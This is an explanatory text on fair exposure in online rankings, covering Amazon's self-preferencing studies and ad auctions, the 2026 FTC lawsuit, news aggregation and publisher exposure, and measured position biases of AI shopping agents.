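The comparison with organic panels can also make sponsored panels look worse than they are. More than half of the other brands' products had no sponsored links, presumably because nobody advertised them. These products would lose exposure in the sponsored network even if Amazon had no brands of its own. This helps explain why 76% of batteries and 68% of backpacks had at least a fifth less exposure there than in the organic network. Duracell, which competes with Amazon's batteries, gained 43% in exposure.

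The audit therefore shows that Amazon promoted its own products heavily in paid space, but it doesn't show that Amazon gave them placements that a rival had offered more for. Outsiders can't check this, because Amazon doesn't publish who pays for its own brands' placements. When members of the US Congress asked about it in 2019, Amazon said it decides how to use the space based on what customers will find most helpful, and that it gives up advertising fees when it promotes its own products.

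### Changing the organic panels

In a later paper, *FaiRIR*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to make organic panels fairer. They applied two standard recommendation algorithms to reviews of 10,429 phones and accessories on Amazon. The most exposed quarter of products received 75% of the exposure, and only 6% to 7% of products had exposure in line with their quality. Some products with ratings between one and two stars got a lot of exposure, while many good ones got little.

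This mismatch arises partly because the researchers measured quality by average star rating. As with the Airbnb listings, most ratings are so similar that this comes close to requiring equal exposure. FaiRIR works with any target, so a platform could choose one that distinguishes more sharply between products.

An algorithm for related items usually works in three steps, and FaiRIR has a version that intervenes at each:

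- **Representation:** the algorithm learns a list of numbers for each product from ratings or purchases. The first version builds fairness into this learning.
- **Similarity:** the algorithm calculates how close two products' lists are. The second version changes this calculation.
- **Selection:** the algorithm fills each panel with the closest products. The third version changes which of them it picks.

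Suppose that at the last step one place is left in a panel, and two kettles have similarity scores of 0.91 and 0.90. If the first already appears on 200 pages and the second on none, choosing the second lowers the similarity score by 0.01 and gives that kettle its first link. A platform could do this without retraining its model.

In tests on the Amazon reviews and on ten million film ratings, FaiRIR reduced exposure bias considerably, often with little or no loss in how related the recommendations were. A survey of online workers also supported the method. But Dash and colleagues estimated exposure with the simulated shopper and did not test the panels in a live shop, so the effect on sales is unknown. FaiRIR also does not change sponsored panels.

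### How advertising decides between similar products

Platforms usually sell sponsored places by auction. Sellers bid an amount per click, and the platform ranks them by a combination of bid and relevance. If two kettles are equally relevant, the higher bid wins. Suppose one click in ten leads to a sale, and kettle A earns its maker $10 per sale while kettle B earns $8. A's maker can pay up to $1.00 per click without losing money and B's only $0.80, so A can win the place every time.

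This produces the same winner-takes-all result as sorting by relevance, but the deciding difference may have nothing to do with shoppers. A seller can bid more because its factory is cheaper to run or its price is higher. It can also bid more because its product is better, since a seller earns more per click when a larger share of visitors buy its kettle. Advertising also helps new sellers, who can buy exposure they wouldn't get in a ranking based on past sales.

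Own brands complicate the auction because the platform would be paying itself. Suppose Amazon and an independent seller each offer a kettle that costs $30 to supply and sells for $40, with a commission of 15%. Again, one click in ten leads to a sale. Amazon earns $1.00 per click from its own kettle. From the rival's kettle it earns $0.60 in commission plus the price of the ad. The rival has $0.40 of profit per click left after commission, and Amazon earns as much from the rival's kettle as from its own only if the rival spends all of that on the ad. Dash and colleagues add that Amazon may know its rivals' bids and can reserve places without an auction.

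Dash and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 Amazon customers in which half did not realise they were seeing advertisements on product pages. Sponsored and organic products also appear together in search results. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) found in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* that sponsored products ranked about seven places higher than organic ones in the same search.

Paid exposure can also improve a product's organic position later. European law makes platforms reveal the main factors behind their rankings, and Amazon's list includes how often customers have bought an item. Suppose two equally good kettles, A and B, have 50 sales each, and a week of advertising brings A ten more. The shop now ranks A first. If first place brings ten sales a week and second place five, after five more weeks without advertising A has 110 sales and B has 75. The gap has grown from 10 to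 35, and an outsider couldn't tell from the ranking that advertising had contributed to it.

Dash and colleagues warn of this delayed effect but do not measure it. A platform could reduce the effect by leaving sales from ads out of the organic score, but it would lose some information about which products people like.

### The 2026 lawsuit over ad prices

On 31 August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon over the prices in these auctions. They allege that Amazon told sellers it ran *second-price* auctions, in which the winner pays one cent more than the next-highest bid, but secretly charged more.

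In TechSpot's (2026) example of the promised rule, a company that bids $15 beats one that bids $12 and pays $12.01. According to the complaint, Amazon added a "soft reserve price" after calculating this amount. With a reserve of $14, the winner would pay $14, and with a reserve above $15, it would presumably pay its full bid.

The FTC alleges that the surcharges began in 2019. It says advertisers in Amazon's main ad programme paid their full bid 30% to 40% of the time in 2021, 70% in 2022 and about 80% in 2024. Under a true second-price rule, a seller can safely bid what a click is worth to it, but it should bid less if it has to pay its own bid. The FTC argues that sellers bid too much because they believed Amazon's description.

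Amazon called the allegation of a company-wide effort to deceive "patently false", according to *Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sue Amazon over inflated advertising prices* (Anderson, 2026). The company argues that sellers adjust their bids based on the results they get, not on descriptions of the auction. Retail Dive reports that, according to Amazon, the inflation-adjusted price of a click in the main programme was flat between 2019 and 2024, while the share of clicks that led to a purchase rose by 24%.

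These figures don't settle the dispute. The price could have stayed flat despite a surcharge if it would otherwise have fallen, and The Next Web points out that Amazon answered a claim about disclosure with data on outcomes. But if sellers do base their bids on results, they may have offset some of the surcharge without knowing about it, which would make the damage smaller than the difference between the two pricing rules suggests. The allegations concern what sellers paid, not whether Amazon favoured its own brands in these auctions.

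### Does Amazon rank its own brands higher?

An earlier FTC suit, from September 2023, accused Amazon of ranking its own products in search results above ones it knew to be better. When a platform ranks its own offers above comparable offers from others, it is called *self-preferencing*, and EU law now forbids the largest platforms from doing it. Researchers have looked for it in Amazon's search results and reached conflicting conclusions.

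In a 2023 study, Farronato and colleagues paid 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the US to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw. It collected 228,281 results from 3,019 searches. Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher than other products in the same search. They were also cheaper and had more reviews, which could justify a higher rank. After the researchers accounted for price, reviews, delivery, how well products matched the search words and whether the placement was sponsored, an advantage of 3.8 places remained, roughly 60% of the advantage of a sponsored placement. Other well-known brands had no clear advantage of this kind.

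Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no self-preferencing in Germany, France and the UK. They measured each product's visibility by multiplying the number of searches for a term by the expected chance of a click at the product's position, then adding up the results over a large set of terms. This is close to exposure as defined earlier, summed over the whole shop.

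Their first study compares each product only with itself. Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon, and Amazon selects one of them for the *offer box*, the part of the page with the buy button. The selected seller changes over time and is sometimes Amazon itself. The researchers tested whether a product became more visible in search when Amazon was the selected seller. They found no statistically significant difference in seven of eight samples. The exception was French bestsellers, which were 4.9% more visible when Amazon was the selected seller.

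Some of the seven results are too imprecise to rule out favouritism. For batteries, the estimated advantage was 24%, but with only 50 products the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11% to +73%. The estimate for bestsellers across the three countries was more precise, at 1.6% with an interval from about −4% to +8%, so a large advantage for Amazon is unlikely there.

The second study compared Amazon Basics products with similar products that other sellers sold under their own brands. The Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible in organic results.

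Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, ran 100 common searches every week on 22 national Amazon sites between mid-2023 and March 2024 and collected more than 8.2 million usable listings. After controlling for price, ratings, fast delivery and sponsorship, he found that Amazon's brands ranked 24 places higher than other products. He made the same comparison for 142 other popular brands, and few had an advantage as large.

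### Why the tests disagree

All of these tests have to separate favouritism from merit, and they can only account for merit that the researchers can observe. For the tests that compare different products, the result is therefore

measured advantage = favouritism + effect of unobserved appeal

If shoppers like Amazon's batteries for a reason missing from the data, such as trust in the brand or easy returns, a neutral ranking will look biased toward them. Real bias can also go undetected if shoppers like the batteries less than the data suggest. For this reason, Waldfogel calls his figure a "rank differential" rather than a measure of bias. Farronato and colleagues also note that they could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product.

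Past sales cause the most difficulty. The table compares how the studies treat them.

| Study | Comparison | Past sales included? | Result for Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farronato and colleagues | Own brands and other products, US | No | 3.8 places higher |
| Waldfogel | Own brands and other products, 22 sites | No | 24 places higher |
| Jürgensmeier and Skiera, first study | Same product with different sellers, three European sites | Yes | Clear advantage in one of eight samples |
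| Jürgensmeier and Skiera, second study | Own brands of Amazon and of other sellers, three European sites | Yes | 46% to 50% less visible |

Including sales in the comparison can hide favouritism, although leaving them out can make a popular product look favoured. Suppose Amazon moved its batteries up ten places for no good reason. They would sell more, and a researcher who then compared them with batteries that sold equally well might find them in similar positions and conclude that nothing was wrong. Jürgensmeier and Skiera have a good reason to include sales, because Amazon says its ranking uses them. But their test shows only whether Amazon breaks its own ranking rule, and a rule that rewards past sales can preserve an earlier advantage.

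The studies also cover different placements. Jürgensmeier and Skiera examined only organic results, while the Indian audit found most of Amazon's advantage in paid panels. Both could be right if Amazon treats its brands neutrally in organic search and promotes them in advertising space.

Another kind of test compares how well products sell from the same position, so researchers don't have to list every quality that matters. If Amazon's own kettle sells less in third place than other kettles do there, Amazon probably ranked it too high. But researchers need sales data for this test, and must know how many of the sales came from the position itself. Amazon has the data and can run the necessary experiment, so it could carry out this test far more reliably than outsiders.

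### What changed in autumn 2023

Tracking a product's position over time helps separate the platform's choices from appeal that researchers can't observe. People's opinion of Amazon's batteries is unlikely to shift in a few weeks, so a sudden drop in the batteries' position is probably due to a change the platform made.

Waldfogel found that Amazon's own brands lost part of their ranking advantage after the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" in September 2023, which made it subject to the ban on self-preferencing from March 2024. The advantage was about 30 places until the end of October 2023, then fell abruptly to about 20 and stayed there, while the positions of other major brands did not change. This is the best evidence that Amazon's treatment of its own brands was a choice and not just a reflection of demand.

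The cause is less certain, because the advantage shrank both inside and outside the EU, and the FTC had filed its first suit that same September. In a December version of the paper, Waldfogel (2024) estimates that only about a quarter of the change came from lower positions for the same products, and the rest from a change in which Amazon products appeared among the top 150 results. Amazon also withdrew some products that autumn, but he finds this does not explain the shift.

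The remaining 20 places could still be due to favouritism, unobserved appeal or both. In its March 2024 compliance report, Amazon states that it ranks all products neutrally, whoever sells them.

### The experiment that hid Amazon's brands

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) tested whether shoppers are worse off, which none of the studies above measures. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, they used a browser extension to change what people saw on Amazon. They recruited US shoppers between June and October 2023 and randomly divided them into three groups. One group saw the normal site, another saw it without most of Amazon's brands, and the third saw it with the same number of products removed at random.

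Each participant chose six everyday products, such as batteries or paper towels, for a wish list. One in three won a product from their list and the rest of a $50 budget as a gift card, which gave all participants a reason to choose carefully. The main analysis covered 1,549 people who completed the task.

Hiding Amazon's brands reduced their share of the chosen products from 9% to 2% in the categories where Amazon sold them. People picked substitutes with similar prices, ratings and delivery. The clearest difference was that the substitutes had about 19,000 reviews on average, compared with 28,000 in the normal group. Participants did not search more, and over the next eight weeks they did not visit other shops more often. Among the 158 people in the satisfaction analysis, those who could not see Amazon's brands were about as happy with their products as the others.

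The experiment also separated the effect of position from the effect of quality. When the extension removed a product, everything below it moved up, so people saw some products higher than Amazon had ranked them. From people's choices, Farronato and colleagues estimate that position accounts for about half of the link between a product's rank and its attractiveness to shoppers. The other half reflects quality the researchers could not otherwise observe.

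They then built a model of demand to estimate *consumer surplus*, the value that shoppers get from a product beyond the price they pay.

| Change | Estimated effect on consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Remove Amazon's brands | −5.5% |
| Remove the same number of products at random | −3.2% |
| Move Amazon's brands down four places | −0.33% |

The first figure is $0.18 per search, and about a tenth of it comes from other sellers raising their prices. More than half of the loss would occur whichever products were left out, because a shorter list gives people fewer options.

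The four places in the last row are the advantage that Amazon's brands had over products with similar visible characteristics. The researchers used people's choices to account for unobserved quality, which by their estimate explained roughly half of this apparent favouritism and left about two places unexplained. Moving the brands down by only two places also lowered surplus slightly, because some shoppers strongly prefer Amazon's brands and lose more from the demotion than others gain.

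The surplus figures depend on the model. The researchers could not estimate from the experiment how strongly price affects demand, so they set this from outside estimates of sellers' profit margins. The model also lets sellers change their prices but not improve their products, enter the market or leave it. All participants were frequent Amazon shoppers who used a computer, and 78% of those in the main analysis were women. The product categories already had many alternatives.

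One of the three researchers, Andrey Fradkin, became an Amazon employee on 11 August 2025, six days after they submitted the working paper. They disclose this in the paper and say they had completed the research before his appointment. Boston University and Harvard Business School paid for the research. In slides from September 2025, Farronato and colleagues add that they had not discussed any later changes with Fradkin. The disclosure is not evidence of bias, but a finding this useful to Amazon would be more convincing if an independent team reproduced it.

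### Harm to shoppers and unfairness to sellers

A ranking can be unfair to sellers without hurting shoppers, as in the example of the two kettles with different commission rates. If Amazon always put its own batteries ahead of a rival's equally good ones at the same price, a study of consumer surplus would not detect the unfairness to the rival.

The field experiment's result on demotion is therefore weak evidence about whether sellers get a fair share. Moving Amazon's brands down four places would cost shoppers about one cent per search. Whether the demotion is worth that cost depends on how much rival sellers would gain, which the researchers did not estimate, and on how many of the four places Amazon's brands deserved.

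The two interests may conflict less if the ranking varies between shoppers. Farronato and colleagues found no sign that Amazon adapted its results to people's demographic characteristics. If Amazon put its own batteries first for shoppers who prefer them and rotated them with similar batteries for everyone else, rivals could gain exposure with little or no harm to shoppers.

A hidden surcharge that raised every seller's advertising costs equally might not change the order of products, but it could still cause harm if sellers passed the cost on in higher prices. The FTC claims that this is largely what happened.

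Sellers can't count on shoppers to punish favouritism. Jürgensmeier and Skiera surveyed 300 frequent online shoppers in the UK, and 78% already suspected that Amazon favoured products it sold itself. 74% said they would keep buying as much from Amazon even if an investigation proved it. Shoppers might still end up worse off over several years if rival makers gave up or stopped improving their products, but an eight-week experiment could not detect that.

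## News articles and publishers

Most readers of a news article arrive within a day, so a publisher whose article misses the top place seldom gets another chance, whereas a seller whose kettle misses it this week may get it next week. News also differs from shopping because many outlets report the same event, often from the same agency text, so near-duplicates are normal. The public has a stake in the ranking alongside readers and publishers, because people rely on news when they vote and judge officials.

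News articles go out of date quickly, so a recommender has to estimate a new article's relevance mainly from its text and labels. Higley and colleagues found that models which learn a separate set of numbers for each article don't work in a live service, because the service must choose from fresh articles every day. The recommender in *D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025), for example, links each unread article to everyone who read the three existing articles with the most similar text, so a rewritten report can be linked to the readers of the original.

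### One event, five reports

Suppose a passenger train derails at 8:30 one morning and five outlets report it.

| Outlet | Published | Report | Usual audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local paper | 9:00 | Own reporter at the scene | Small |
| News agency | 9:20 | Own reporting by phone | Medium |
| National paper | 9:40 | Agency text with a new headline | Largest |
| Broadcaster | 11:00 | Interviews with rail engineers | Large |
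| Website | 12:00 | Rewrite of the local paper's report | Small |

A news aggregator, which collects articles from many publishers, can first group reports of the same event. It turns each text into a list of numbers and puts articles with similar lists into one cluster. Without clustering, five reports of one event might fill the top five places and get 2.95 units of exposure under the DCG weights. Grouped into a single entry in first place, they share 1 unit. Readers see more events, and publishers with other stories move up, but the five outlets together lose about two thirds of their exposure.

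How exposure is shared depends on how similar two texts must be to be placed in the same cluster. A loose threshold may include a broadcaster's interviews on the same story, although they add something new. A strict one may leave out a website's rewrite of another outlet's article and give it a separate entry, so an outlet can gain exposure by changing a copied text just enough to fall below the threshold.

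The aggregator then picks one article for the main headline and puts the other four behind a link. If one reader in ten opens the link, each of those four gets at most a tenth of the main article's exposure. Choosing the newest article favours the website, and choosing the outlet with the largest audience favours the national paper, which did no reporting. Choosing the earliest article favours the local paper here, but in another case it would reward an outlet that published before checking the facts.

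Finally, the aggregator ranks the cluster against other events. If it treats the number of outlets covering an event as a sign of its importance, every additional report raises the whole cluster's rank, and the lead article gets most of the benefit. The website could then gain readers partly because four other newsrooms covered the derailment.

Google Discover is a personalised feed for people who have not typed a query (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google Discover*). Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*, reports that Google appears to have started grouping publishers with related stories below a prominent AI summary. The summary would then take the most visible place instead of any of the grouped publishers, and a reader satisfied with it might visit none of them.

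### Balancing publishers instead of articles

Having two articles take turns in the top position works badly when the audience shrinks by the hour. Suppose two equally good reports appear together, 1,000 readers visit in the first hour, and the number halves every hour after that. If the reports swap places each hour for six hours, one is on top for 1,313 readers and the other for 656. Choosing the top report at random for each reader would give both about 984. But if one report is published later, random choice can't make up for the readers who came before it, and a system that tries to correct the imbalance afterward may have no readers left to show the report to.

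Publishers outlast individual articles, so a platform can balance their exposure across stories. If it ranks the national paper first for the derailment, it can rank the local paper first for a council vote, provided their reports of each event are about equally good. FairCo's news simulation already added up exposure by group in this way. The platform has to count readers rather than first-place rankings, because the top report on an election result attracts far more readers than the top report on a council vote. Even a perfect balance between publishers doesn't ensure that the public saw the best report of the derailment.

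The articles in news search results can change faster than the outlets. For *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) repeated each search on Google's News tab five times, three hours apart. They measured overlap as the number of results two searches shared, divided by the number of distinct results across both. From one search to the next, the overlap averaged 0.54 for articles and 0.65 for outlets, so some of the new articles came from outlets that were already on the page.

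Singh and Joachims compared publishers directly in a small news test, using the two sources with the most articles in the Yow dataset, a collection of news items that people had rated. Sorting by rating nearly satisfied the disparate treatment constraint, whereas the demographic parity constraint moved the second source sharply upward. The disparate impact constraint, which concerns clicks, also required a substantial correction. It lowered DCG more than the disparate treatment constraint did, but less than demographic parity.

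This result comes from one random sample of articles. Singh and Joachims also added a little random noise to the ratings to break ties, so the order of articles that readers had rated equally was random. The test illustrates how much the criteria can differ in their results for two publishers, but it is weak evidence of how often a real news ranking would satisfy them.

### Recommended, seen and opened

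All of these methods require a measure of each publisher's exposure, and a news app's logs may record only part of it. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, used records from one mobile news app between January and June 2026 to compare what users said they wanted, what the app recommended and what they opened. The data covered 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

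| Comparison | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The user's most-read category was among their stated interests | 77.2% | 61.5% |
| An opened article was on that day's recommendation list | 11.3% | 9.1% |
| An opened article was among the top five on that list | 5.0% | 3.4% |

Park calculated the chance figure for the first row by shuffling stated interests between users. For the other rows, it is the hit rate expected if each list were drawn at random from the articles the app recommended to anyone that day.

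About 65% of clicks came through headline sections, 14% through category pages and 9% through the home feed. A publisher could therefore have a fair share of the recommendation lists and still be almost absent from the places where people open most articles, and an audit of the lists alone would not show this.

Recommendations were spread more evenly over publishers than clicks were, but the difference was no longer reliable once Park corrected for the number of articles. On an entropy scale where 1 means equal shares, recommendations scored 0.91 and clicks 0.63 before the correction. People receive far more recommendations than they open, and a user who opens only one article gets the lowest possible score for clicks. Park therefore used random samples of each user's recommendations, equal in number to the articles the user had opened. Clicks remained more concentrated on a few news categories.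 Among the 251 users with the fullest records, the sum of squared category shares was 0.082 higher for clicks than for recommendations.

The app in the audit recorded that it had produced a list, but not whether anyone looked at it. Park couldn't tell whether a click came before or after that day's recommendation, and a click doesn't show that someone read the article. The data come from one app, and because there was no experiment, they can't establish what the recommendations caused.

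### Which publishers the platforms favour

Hernandes and Corsi ran 2,298 popular searches in Brazil, the UK and the US in spring 2024, and collected 143,976 results from 4,296 outlets. A single results page usually looked balanced, and in 40% of searches no outlet appeared twice. Across all searches, though, about 90 outlets (2.1%) supplied half of the results. In a 2017 audit of Google's Top Stories box, 20 of 678 sources had more than half of the impressions (Search Engine Roundtable, *CJR Audit Claims Google Shows Limited Number Of News Sources*, 2019).

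When Hernandes and Corsi gave higher positions more weight, the Gini index over outlets rose from 0.82 to 0.92. That increase needs checking, because their weighted shares for the top four, eight and ten outlets imply that all ten had almost equal exposure.

Large newsrooms cover more events, so concentration alone doesn't prove unfairness. Hernandes and Corsi therefore compared Google's results with a database of what outlets had published. Each extra article on a topic raised an outlet's chance of appearing by 10.4%. Outlets that write more about a topic may cover it better, but the finding also suggests that publishers can gain by splitting one report into several. Outlets with higher quality ratings appeared more often, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for popularity. In the UK, for example, the *Daily Mail* appeared more often than the *Guardian*, although its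 quality rating was about half the *Guardian*'s.

The two researchers also found a slight lean to the left. In the US, outlets further to the right ranked lower even after accounting for popularity. But political leaning had no significant effect on how many results an outlet got, and more than half of the British and American outlets had no political rating.

AI systems seem to concentrate attention further. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared the news sites that five AI systems cite with the sites people visit, measuring concentration as the sum of squared percentage shares. In the median country, citations were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as concentrated as visits. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries, so the systems don't simply copy existing popularity.

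Carragher also measured concentration by owner. If one company owns two outlets with 20% of visits each, they add 800 to the index when counted separately (20² + 20²) and 1,600 when counted together (40²). For ordinary news traffic, concentration measured by owner was a median 1.30 times as high as concentration measured by outlet. A platform that balances exposure among outlets can therefore still give most of it to one company.

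Some of the extra concentration may be unavoidable, because an AI answer cites only a few sources. The questions were mostly in English and came from a commercial panel, and fewer than half of the cited sites had a known owner. Citations are also a poor measure of readers gained, since people click on about one AI citation in twenty, according to an estimate Carragher refers to.

A feed can cover more topics while showing fewer publishers. Early tracking data in Search Engine Journal's *Google Discover Update* suggest that a change to Discover in February 2026 widened the range of topics but gave the space to fewer publishers in some markets. This matters to newsrooms because Discover supplied two thirds of Google's traffic to leading UK and US publishers, according to Press Gazette. Press Gazette also reports that X posts and YouTube videos are taking places that once went to news sites.

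A platform can also reduce the total exposure available to news publishers. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents such a decline. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) reports that X's algorithmic timeline contained less news than its chronological one, but that the news was of higher quality.

The dispute over Apple News shows that simply counting stories settles little. In February 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson complained to Apple that the app suppressed conservative outlets (Fortune, 2026). He relied on the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, which had found no conservative source among 620 top stories in January. According to Senator Blackburn's office (2026), 440 of those stories came from outlets that the ratings service AllSides places on the left. After its report went viral on 11 February, the watchdog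 counted eight articles from right-leaning outlets, or 2%, among the daily top stories, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026).

The watchdog has a political interest in the result and looked at only 20 stories each morning. Testing for fair exposure would also require data on how many comparable articles right-leaning outlets had offered and how much Apple's readers wanted them. The count does not show whether software or people chose the stories. Semafor's *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure* describes a small staff of editors behind the app.

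### When democratic aims conflict with equal exposure

Equal exposure protects publishers from arbitrary losses. The legal scholar Natali Helberger starts instead from what citizens need, and her work has led to four models of a democratic news recommender. The liberal model serves people's own interests, the participatory model helps them take part in public life, the deliberative model brings competing views together, and the critical model makes room for marginalised voices.

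Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues turned these ideas into five measures, known as RADio. Each compares two distributions:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics or difficulty of the recommended articles and of those the reader chose before |
| Fragmentation | News stories that different readers receive |
| Activation | Emotional tone of the recommended and the available articles |
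| Representation | Political parties or views in the recommended and the available articles |
| Alternative voices | Balance of minority and majority voices in the recommended and the available articles |

RADio gives higher positions more weight and measures the difference with *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. For two distributions P and Q with average M, this is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P × log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q × log₂(Q/M)

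The score is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If 60% of available political articles are about the government and 40% about the opposition, a list with a 90–10 split scores 0.09 before the position weights. Whether a low score is good depends on the democratic aim. A service that wants citizens to debate the same events needs low fragmentation, while one that caters to personal interests may accept more.

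Li and colleagues' D-RDW lets editors set quotas for the kinds of articles in a recommendation list. In their test with articles from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, the quotas for each list of 20 were three articles mentioning only governing parties, three mentioning only the opposition, three mentioning both, three mentioning independents or foreign parties, and eight mentioning none. The system met these party quotas. Ordinary neural recommenders produced much more uneven lists, with a Gini index of about 0.88 over the party groups, compared with 0.25 for the quotas.

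Quotas of this kind can make exposure unequal. Suppose 90 available articles mention only the government, ten mention only the opposition, and all are equally relevant. Reserving three places for each group gives each opposition article nine times the chance of appearing that a government article has. A deliberative recommender is designed to do this, but the writer of one of the 90 may find it unfair.

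The derailment creates a different conflict, because equal exposure can make original reporting unprofitable. Suppose the local paper's careful report cost $1,500 to produce and the website's rewrite cost $20. Readers click on both equally often, so the system gives them the same relevance. The two articles share 100,000 views, and each view earns two cents. With equal exposure, each outlet earns $1,000, so the paper loses $500 and the website makes $980. If the report had all the views, the paper would make $500. Readers lose nothing measurable today from the equal split, but the paper may not send a reporter to the next accident.

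A platform can avoid this by counting original reporting as part of merit, or by treating the rewrite as a copy with no separate claim to exposure. Either way, it has to judge who did the reporting. It can't do so from click-based relevance scores, and the judgement is difficult when several outlets work from the same press release.

The aims are easier to combine when the reports are equally careful. A service can then show different readers different outlets' reports of the derailment. Readers still have the same event to discuss, and fragmentation does not rise, because it is measured by the stories people receive rather than the individual articles.

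### How newsrooms rank their own articles

A newspaper that ranks only its own articles doesn't have to balance exposure among rival publishers, but it still has to decide which articles people see. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* does this. Editors place the first four articles on the front page by hand, along with three or four others further down. Software fills most of the remaining places from a pool that the editors also choose.

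The software gives each article three scores from 0 to 100 and combines them as

0.50 × popularity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × performance

Popularity is based on the number of recent clicks, and performance is based on the share of people who click an article after seeing it on the front page. Recency combines the publication time with a news value that journalists set when they publish the article.

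Clicks therefore determine 75% of the score directly. Suppose two equally good articles both score 60 for recency and 50 for performance, but one has a popularity score of 80 and the other 40, because the first had a better position that morning. Their totals are 67.5 and 47.5. Even the maximum recency score would add only 10 points to the second article, so an editor who wanted it on top would have to put it there manually.

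In a 34-day test with about 58,000 subscribers, *Aftenposten* reduced these weights to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20 and gave the remaining 0.20 to a personal score learned from reading histories. The click-through rate rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, mostly because people scrolled past fewer articles. Clicks per user rose by only 1.2%. Exposure also became slightly more even across sections such as world news and sport, with the Gini index falling from 0.650 to 0.615. Holzleitner and colleagues left out articles that nobody clicked on, so the test can't show whether personalisation helped the most neglected ones.

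Seven of the nine organisations in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* personalise some of what they offer, but another dropped personalised news after six months, partly because of worries about echo chambers. Diversity came up in nine of the 15 interviews. Some teams use dashboards to show editors what the system recommends. One product manager wanted recommendations to keep people on the platform, but said the team could measure only fairly short-term results, such as clicks and plays.

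Even a simple "most read" list depends on how far back it counts clicks. One engineer pointed out that a list covering the last 24 hours still puts yesterday's most popular article first at four in the afternoon. A shorter window would give new articles a better chance, but the order would depend more on luck because it would be based on fewer clicks.

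## AI assistants that pick one product

A shopper who asks an AI assistant for a good kettle may get the name of one product and never see the list it came from. When two equally good kettles take the top two places on an ordinary page, the second gets 63% as much exposure as the first under the DCG weights. It gets no exposure if the assistant always names only the first.

A *shopping agent* is an AI system that compares products on someone's behalf and recommends or buys one. It usually relies on a large language model, which is software that learns from vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) outlines how three services work. Amazon's Rufus retrieves a set of products and then reasons over them, ChatGPT's shopping feature searches across retailers and combines the results, and Google's AI Mode draws on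 an index of 50 billion listings. As in any cascade, a product missed in the first step can't be recommended or bought. The outline doesn't include how much weight each service gives to price, ratings or position.

With one recommendation per shopper, an item's exposure is the chance that the agent picks it:

Exposure(i) = Σⱼ P(i, j) × c(i, j)

This is the earlier exposure formula with human attention, v(j), replaced by c(i, j), the probability that the agent picks item i in position j given the other products on the list. People differ in how far they scroll and what they like, but millions of shoppers may use the same model, so its tendencies can determine what all of them see.

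### The ACES experiments

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues measured these habits in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* using ACES, a mock online shop. Each page shows eight real products of one kind, such as office lamps or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot and is told to choose something that would suit a typical person, then puts one product in the cart.

In August 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on almost 4,000 pages each. They shuffled the products on every page, randomly varied prices, ratings and review counts, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" to random listings. Because all of this was random, the effects can't come from better products having better positions.

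The table shows how each change affects a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The figures for moving up a row follow from the published trade-offs between position and price.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the second row to the first | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add the shop's "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
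| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The assistants sometimes favoured other positions over the top left corner, where a ranked list starts. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. Moving the product from the bottom right to the top left corner produced half that gain. When the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

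These differences change what advertising is worth. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller who moves up to the first row can charge 113% more without losing sales, or 96% more if the listing has a "Sponsored" tag. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tag nearly cancels the benefit of the first row, so the seller can charge just 4% more.

The agents also missed small differences between otherwise identical products. When one of the eight was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick it 64% of the time and GPT-4o 26%, but Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.5%. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to pick it 72% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 29%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never. Random choice would miss the better product 87.5% of the time in either test. In some of their explanations, the models treated a lower price as a probable display error.

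### When an update moves the market

During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the final Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers gave both versions the same products. Moving a product to the top row lowered its odds of selection by 7% with the preview but raised them by 80% with the final version. Although the sellers had changed nothing, the Fitbit Versa, a fitness watch, lost 25 percentage points of market share, and a different brand's office lamp became the most popular.

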